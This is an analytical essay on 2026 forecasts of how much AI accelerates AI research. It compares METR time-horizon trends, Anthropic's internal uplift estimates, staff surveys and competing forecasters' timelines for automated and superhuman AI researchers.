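2. Algorithms improve two to three times as fast, since training compute grew no faster than before and they had to supply the whole acceleration.
3. Researchers get four to nine times as much done, if labor matters as much as computing power for experiments and AI has not increased the latter.
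4. The uplift has since grown to about ten, because the easier ideas run out sooner.

The last step is the least precise. Suppose the initial uplift is six, and researchers have since gone through one year's worth of ideas more than they otherwise would have. If each year's worth raises the research effort needed by 30 percent, and extra labor has to supply all of it, the uplift has to grow by a factor of 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, from six to about ten. If the increase in effort were 10 percent, the uplift would have to grow to a little over seven.

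METR's own uncertainty about the first step matters more. The table applies the second and third steps to several values from the assessment, assuming compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past. The last column attributes only 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and the rest to additional staff.

| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labor uplift if AI caused all of it | Labor uplift if AI caused 80% |
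|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 7.7 |

Because the labor uplift is estimated by squaring the speedup in progress, moderate uncertainty about progress becomes large uncertainty about labor. METR's assessment is compatible with a labor uplift anywhere from 2 to 25, before any correction for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra herself says that an uplift substantially above or below ten is plausible.

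Kwa's calculation gives a much lower figure for the second quarter of 2026, about 2.5. He also needed an uplift of only 3.5 to double the pace of research. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's second step, which Kwa skipped by applying the formula directly to the overall speed of research and development. With her second step and his exponent of 0.55, tripling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 7.4. Her allowance for harder ideas accounts for most of the rest.

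Kwa also started from different evidence than Cotra, working forward from code output rather than backward from benchmark scores. By Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would take a hundredfold increase in code output. The formula would also give a tenfold uplift if agents helped with other work too, for example if code output rose 25-fold and the output of other work rose fourfold. The 8-fold figure is from the spring, and code output was rising quickly. But for a tenfold uplift by October, it would have had to rise a great deal more, or AI would have had to become useful for planning and interpretation, where it is still weak in tests.

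Cotra notes that her figure is close to what employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The agreement is encouraging but adds little, because the same employees' median estimate in March was four, when the company thought progress was well short of doubling and Kwa's method would have given about 2.4 (5.8 times as much code in the first quarter, to the power 0.5).

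An uplift of four or five by October seems better supported than ten. It follows from METR's central estimates without Cotra's last step, and it is consistent with Kwa's lower figure having risen since the spring.

### Horizons and effects side by side

The table lists the longest horizons among public models alongside what people observed at about the same time. The code figures compare the output of Anthropic's engineers with their output from 2021 to 2024.

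| Period | Best public 50% horizon | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), later somewhat longer | Experienced open-source developers are about 20% slower with AI |
| Late 2025 | 5 to 6.5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2) | 2.5 times as much code |
| Early 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.8 times as much code; none of the 15 staff with a final answer thinks replacement likely |
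| Spring 2026 | at least 12 hours | 8 times as much code; 5 of 18 staff give replacement at least even odds within three months |
| July 2026 | at least 12 hours | Anthropic privately puts its research speed just below twice what it would be without AI |
| October and November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | Progress about twice as fast as before October 2025; staff report a 12-fold speed-up |

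The effects grew with the horizon, but the rows are too different to fit a curve to them, because the first comes from a randomized trial and the others from one company's records and opinions. METR's follow-up trial did not produce a second reliable figure, mainly because so many developers refused to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also changed who took part. The refusals suggest developers had come to value the tools, but don't show how much.

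The horizons also don't match the models used by Anthropic's staff, who had Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company and later had Model 2. The 5.8-fold increase in code in early 2026 is therefore partly due to a stronger model than Opus 4.6. Matching horizons to effects would require each internal model's horizon and the date most employees got access to it. According to Brinsa, METR's assessment used such dates for models that Anthropic never released.

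### Did a large uplift come at a shorter horizon than expected?

Greenblatt had suggested that AI research might speed up substantially once models could complete one-month tasks (160 working hours) 80 percent of the time. In November 2026, the best public models had a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours. If their 80 percent horizon was four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models, it was between three and seven hours. Reaching 160 hours would take another 4.5 to 6 doublings, or 16 to 21 months at the current pace.

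Better internal models explain only part of this. Even if Anthropic's staff had a model two doublings (about seven months) ahead of the public ones, its 80 percent horizon would be 11 to 27 hours, at least six times too short. If progress has doubled and AI is the main reason, the acceleration came at a much shorter horizon than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That prediction would have been about right at the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. With 80 percent of that increase due to AI, AI contributed a factor of about 1.2.

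METR's 20-hour bound for a tenfold speed-up has held up better. By the time Cotra estimated a tenfold uplift, the best public models had time horizons above 20 hours, but not by much, so the bound would have given little warning.

Agents with short time horizons can speed up research considerably, partly because researchers can keep charge of a long project and give the agent the short tasks within it. The Anthropic employee whose colleagues used to skip experiments needed code that took a day or two to write. An agent that reliably writes such code lets a team test ten ideas in the time it used to spend on one or two, even if the agent couldn't have planned the project. This kind of uplift doesn't require an agent that can do a one-month project by itself, which is the milestone some forecasters ask about.

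The same division of work explains how AI can speed up research a lot while replacing few researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". The forecasts that require a horizon of a year or more are about an AI that does all the coding by itself, and nothing observed at Anthropic contradicts them. The evidence does count against using the date when AI replaces researchers to estimate when it accelerates research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so research could speed up considerably more while junior researchers keep their jobs.

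### What companies could measure directly

Companies have better data for answering these questions than time horizons. In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic publish how algorithmic efficiency changes over time. If a company regularly published how much computing power it needs to train a model to a given level, outsiders could see whether algorithms were improving three times as fast, a figure Cotra had to infer from benchmark scores. Publishing spending on staff and on computing power for experiments would help separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary growth.

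Records of how researchers spend their time would help with Kwa's calculation. For an eightfold increase in code, his model implies that AI makes an hour of coding about eight times as productive if people still spend half their time coding, but 23 times as productive if that share has fallen to 17 percent. He also wants companies to adjust their figures for code that is longer than necessary or barely useful.

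Surveys are still worth running because they are cheap and cover kinds of work that no benchmark does. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions, and in its own survey it asks separately how much faster people work and how much more value they produce. Speed and value can differ a lot when AI mainly produces things that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. When asking about replacement, a company could ask for a percentage, report how long each person had used the model, and repeat the questions with each new model.

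Some of this data is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic redacted similar material from METR's assessment. An outside evaluator could still check the figures privately and publish a range, as METR did for the overall pace of progress, but only if the company agrees to share the data. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion.

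## Why developers and outside forecasters read the same trend differently

Until companies publish such data, most people who want to predict when AI research will be automated have to start from METR's graph. They can accept every data point on it and still predict dates years apart. Neither the forecasters who work at AI companies nor those who study the companies from outside are consistently more cautious.

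### Two readers of one graph

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the figures Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026: a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. Ana thinks AI can do a junior researcher's job once it completes 40-hour tasks half the time. On the current trend, AI will reach that threshold in two months.

Ben's threshold requires AI to complete tasks that take a working month (167 hours) 80 percent of the time. He assumes that 80 percent horizons are a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, and that horizons on messy, real research are a tenth as long as on benchmarks. His threshold is therefore a measured 50 percent horizon of 167 × 5 × 10 = 8,350 hours, which is 309 times the current one, or 8.3 doublings away.

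| Assumption | Doublings | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's requirement, 40 hours at 50% success | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 167 hours instead of 40 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Tenfold discount for messy work | 3.3 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Ben's requirement in total | 8.3 | about 30 | about 58 |

Ana's date is January 2027 and Ben's is May 2029. If Ben also expects growth to fall back to the older rate, his date moves to September 2031. The required number of hours accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between them at the current pace.

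The tenfold discount for messy work is the largest adjustment and the hardest to check, but some evidence suggests that it is not too pessimistic. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With the slope of 0.7 used earlier, this corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about two and a half hours, about one-eleventh of METR's 27 hours. The match with Ben's guess is partly luck, since OpenAI's agents and tasks differ from METR's.

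Ben's assumptions also imply that today's agents can do half-hour pieces of real research 80 percent of the time. In Naam's figures, the internal 80 percent horizon at the start of September was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, which suggests that even half an hour is generous. Starting from 12 minutes would add about five months to Ben's estimated wait.

If growth is faster than exponential, the two dates move closer together. When each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, Ben waits 21 months instead of 30, and Ana's date hardly changes.

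### Different targets

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the automated "research intern" it had set as a goal the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's intern target sounds like Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold but is much easier to meet. An AI system could meet OpenAI's definition without replacing any junior researchers, whereas Anthropic's old threshold covered the whole job, including the poorly defined parts.

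The definition also doesn't specify a success rate. By Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's November figures, the agents got 79 percent of checks on training runs right but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A system that fails half of its three-hour assignments may still occasionally finish a three-day one, so the September announcement and the November figures can both be true. But someone who heard only the announcement could easily think it meant a horizon of several days.

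OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered a stricter milestone in *Automating AI Research*, an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no humans involved. He put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent and did not expect it in 2026.

The AI Futures Project's milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company would have one if it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a company would probably reach this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

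| Who | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research intern that does well-defined tasks under direction | September 2026, declared met |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028, a goal |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor without humans | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

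Lifland and colleagues expect a milestone harder than OpenAI's supervised researcher to arrive before OpenAI's target date, so the two disagree by more than the dates suggest. But OpenAI's date is a goal, not a median forecast, and the company may privately expect to reach it early or late.

People also disagree about what METR's graph measures. Clark says it shows a rise in how long AI systems can work independently, which is the first misreading Kwa corrects in his January note for METR. But Clark's broader point still holds. He observes that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and that current horizons are longer than that. This is a reason to expect AI to take over many tasks, but we can't infer from it when AI will be able to do a job made up of them.

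### Access to internal data

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. After 11 weeks with the company's data, most of the team thought progress had roughly doubled, evidently because of what they had seen.

Outsiders also see weaker models, run with less computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models than they release and may run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is rough, but companies plausibly do use more computing power than the public. A horizon measured on a public model with limited computing power could therefore understate what the company's own researchers get from their agents.

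In its April update, the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated research sooner than it did, and were saying so in public and in private. The team gave this little weight because many other researchers expected it later. The team now thinks the bullish insiders were closer to the truth, but it would have been hard to know in April which insiders to believe.

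Lack of access to internal data can't explain the whole disagreement. Clark works at Anthropic, yet he says his forecast is based mainly on public information, and his essay consists largely of published benchmark results. Naam, among the most skeptical outsiders, bases his case on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz adds that six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so people who were surprised in November had also overlooked some public evidence.

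Developers and outside forecasters would not agree even if both had full access to the evidence. METR writes in its assessment of Anthropic that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

Naam argues that Anthropic should publish the sort of figures OpenAI does, and calls its failure to do so irresponsible. He considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, in which case its pace could have doubled even with short horizons at OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't test this without comparable data from all three companies.

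Outsiders may see even less in the future. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI that is advanced at coding or research for internal use. The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Scarce computing power came up in ten interviews. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access to customers a poor use of it. But the pressure to earn revenue, which pushes companies toward release, also came up in ten interviews.

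### Ruling a capability out and predicting its arrival

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th percentile about 40. On this forecast, models would probably not pass 40 hours until after 2026. But a company could not have ruled out that they would do so during 2026, because the chance was about one in five.

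A developer deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about the unlikely but dangerous end of a forecast than about the middle. METR used the 97.5th percentile for the same reason when it projected OpenAI's horizons in 2025. A forecaster asked for a date will normally give the median. A forecaster and a developer can therefore agree on the probabilities, while the forecaster says "not yet" and the developer says "we can't exclude it".

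Developers' and outside forecasters' readings differ more when the measurement is more uncertain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is reasonable to plot on a graph, but its uncertainty interval extended to 66 hours, so someone who considers 40 hours dangerous could not use that measurement alone to show that the model was safe.

Staff surveys can also be read both ways. Five of 18 Anthropic employees gave Mythos Preview at least even odds of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, but most thought it would not. A forecaster could reasonably go with the majority, but for a company that has to rule out replacement, five dissenters among 18 people who know the job well are a serious problem.

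METR gave both kinds of answer about Anthropic's July models. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning below the level at which it expects serious harm. Someone who reads only the second finding could be much more alarmed than METR intended.

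The reverse mistake is to treat a warning as a forecast. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. Companies use such filings to list risks, including unlikely ones, so readers can't tell from the wording how likely Anthropic thought this was.

### Compute and judgment as bottlenecks

Clark thinks most AI research is more like building with Lego than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks and repair it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are rare. He thinks AI can advance itself without having such ideas, though more slowly.

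His own evidence is stronger for engineering than for research. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But this test, like the kernel test, suits agents unusually well.

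On PostTrainBench, agents have to improve small open models through further training, a task closer to a researcher's job. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in the spring of 2026, while the versions human researchers made scored 51 percent. Even Clark, a bullish developer, concludes that AI may be able to automate all of AI engineering but that it is unclear how much of research it can automate, which is the question that matters most for whether AI can replace a researcher.

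OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also says people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will soon join UC Berkeley, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. He was urging caution about the evidence, not predicting that judgment will stay hard for models. The same caution applies to the assessment of Anthropic, where, Lorica notes, much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

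The dispute about computing power concerns a later stage. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to run together. One is that AI will fully automate AI research soon. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. Better models do more research labor. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in labor.
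2. More labor raises the total research effort, even if computing power grows no faster. He thinks this link is somewhat stronger than he had assumed.
3. More research effort produces better models. The easier progress that came with reinforcement learning suggests that this link is stronger too, but only a little if most of the acceleration came from AI adding labor.

On the strictest view of the second link, research can only go as fast as its scarcest input allows. Nine times the labor with the same computing power would then not speed up algorithmic progress at all, whereas under Cotra's square-root assumption it would triple the pace. Davidson argues that the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out the strictest view, because computing power did not start growing faster. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and the benefits of some algorithms may appear only in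 ever larger training runs.

His argument depends on METR's central estimate being accurate. If progress was actually 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as before, and new staff account for part of the speedup, a fairly tight bottleneck is still possible.

Davidson therefore became much more confident in early automation and moderately more confident in runaway progress. He thinks runaway progress "could go either way" and is less confident in it than the AI Futures team is. He also expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never runs away, so this disagreement matters more for what happens after automation than for when automation happens.

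Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies were. This finding deserves little weight because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations and personal connections. People who expect automated research to matter may also be more likely to join a company trying to build it.

### Commercial and reputational interests

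A startup founder told Field and colleagues that leading AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and so must manage investors' expectations. A company in that position has an obvious reason to say that automated research is near. OpenAI wrote its own definition of a research intern, measured its system against that definition, and announced success in the month it had promised. The claim may still be true, but an outsider would trust it more if someone else had measured the system.

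A company can also have a reason to play down AI's effect on its research, because crossing a threshold commits it to extra safeguards and invites regulation. Brinsa contrasts Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed, with the less certain private version. The two documents don't show whether Anthropic wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing its threshold or just shortened a complicated estimate for the public.

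Outside forecasters have reputations to protect. The AI Futures team is known for a scenario with 2027 in its title, and predicting 2027 again makes that scenario look better. But the team spent much of the intervening time publishing later dates, which is unexpected if it was protecting its reputation. Skeptics get attention for contradicting a famous graph. In *Against the METR graph*, Transformer describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share screenshots of the graph, and admits that it regularly cites the graph too. Naam calls the people at METR and AI Futures competent and honest, and blames their errors on a lack of real-world data.

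Someone's interests are therefore a poor guide to whether their date is too early or too late.

### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's January forecast started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her estimate to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, a model reached about 12 hours, and she then guessed over 100, which Clark described in May as not unreasonable. The 27 hours measured in November falls within her original range, though the tasks were harder. She may have revised too far in response to one surprising measurement near saturation.

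*METR Time Horizons*, an outside forecast from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though the prediction also covers 2027.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research did worse. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's central estimates imply about 1.7. The AI Futures team's August forecasts were also too low. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at less than 4 percent.

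The team's dates have moved in both directions since its scenario came out:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028, moved from 2027 during the project. Others have medians from the later 2020s to the early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the team's previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028 (before, late 2029), Lifland mid-2030 (before, early 2032) |
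| August 2026 | Slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Everyone on the team thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author was on the team and described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay in December to expecting less help from AI before full automation. METR's assessment questioned that assumption 11 months later.

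The team has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet by the team's reading of METR's assessment, AI already speeds up progress as much as the scenario predicted it would five months from now. A forecaster who watched only benchmarks would therefore think progress was behind the scenario, while one who watched only research speed would think it was ahead.

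In November, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The team's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate for November, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

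Most of these methods rely on the same company's data and staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team says METR's assessment was the biggest reason it changed its mind. If the true acceleration is near the low end of METR's range, the team's August forecasts were not far off, and someone who trusted those forecasts could reasonably have revised them less.

### Which disagreements narrowed in 2026

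Forecasters disagree less about the growth rate than they did. Horizons have doubled every three to four months for a year, so it is hard to use the seven-month rate without explaining why growth will slow. Ben can still defend 2029, but for 2031 he needs an argument about limits on computing power or reinforcement learning.

The evidence also suggests that AI can accelerate research substantially before it can do nearly all of it. Davidson, Cotra and the AI Futures team now agree on this, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have been clear earlier. They still disagree about how much AI speeds up research and whether companies other than Anthropic have experienced this speedup.

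The required horizon is still disputed, and some forecasters have stopped looking for one. The AI Futures Project once called METR's suite the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they also use AI companies' revenue. None of the simple extrapolations in their November update depends on a required horizon.

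There is more disagreement about how much to discount for messy work now that skeptics have their first large body of internal evidence, the figures from OpenAI and Google. If OpenAI's internal horizon of about two and a half hours doubled every 3.6 months, its agents would succeed at 24-hour research tasks half the time by November 2027. Naam thinks growth on real work is far slower, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon rose much less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.
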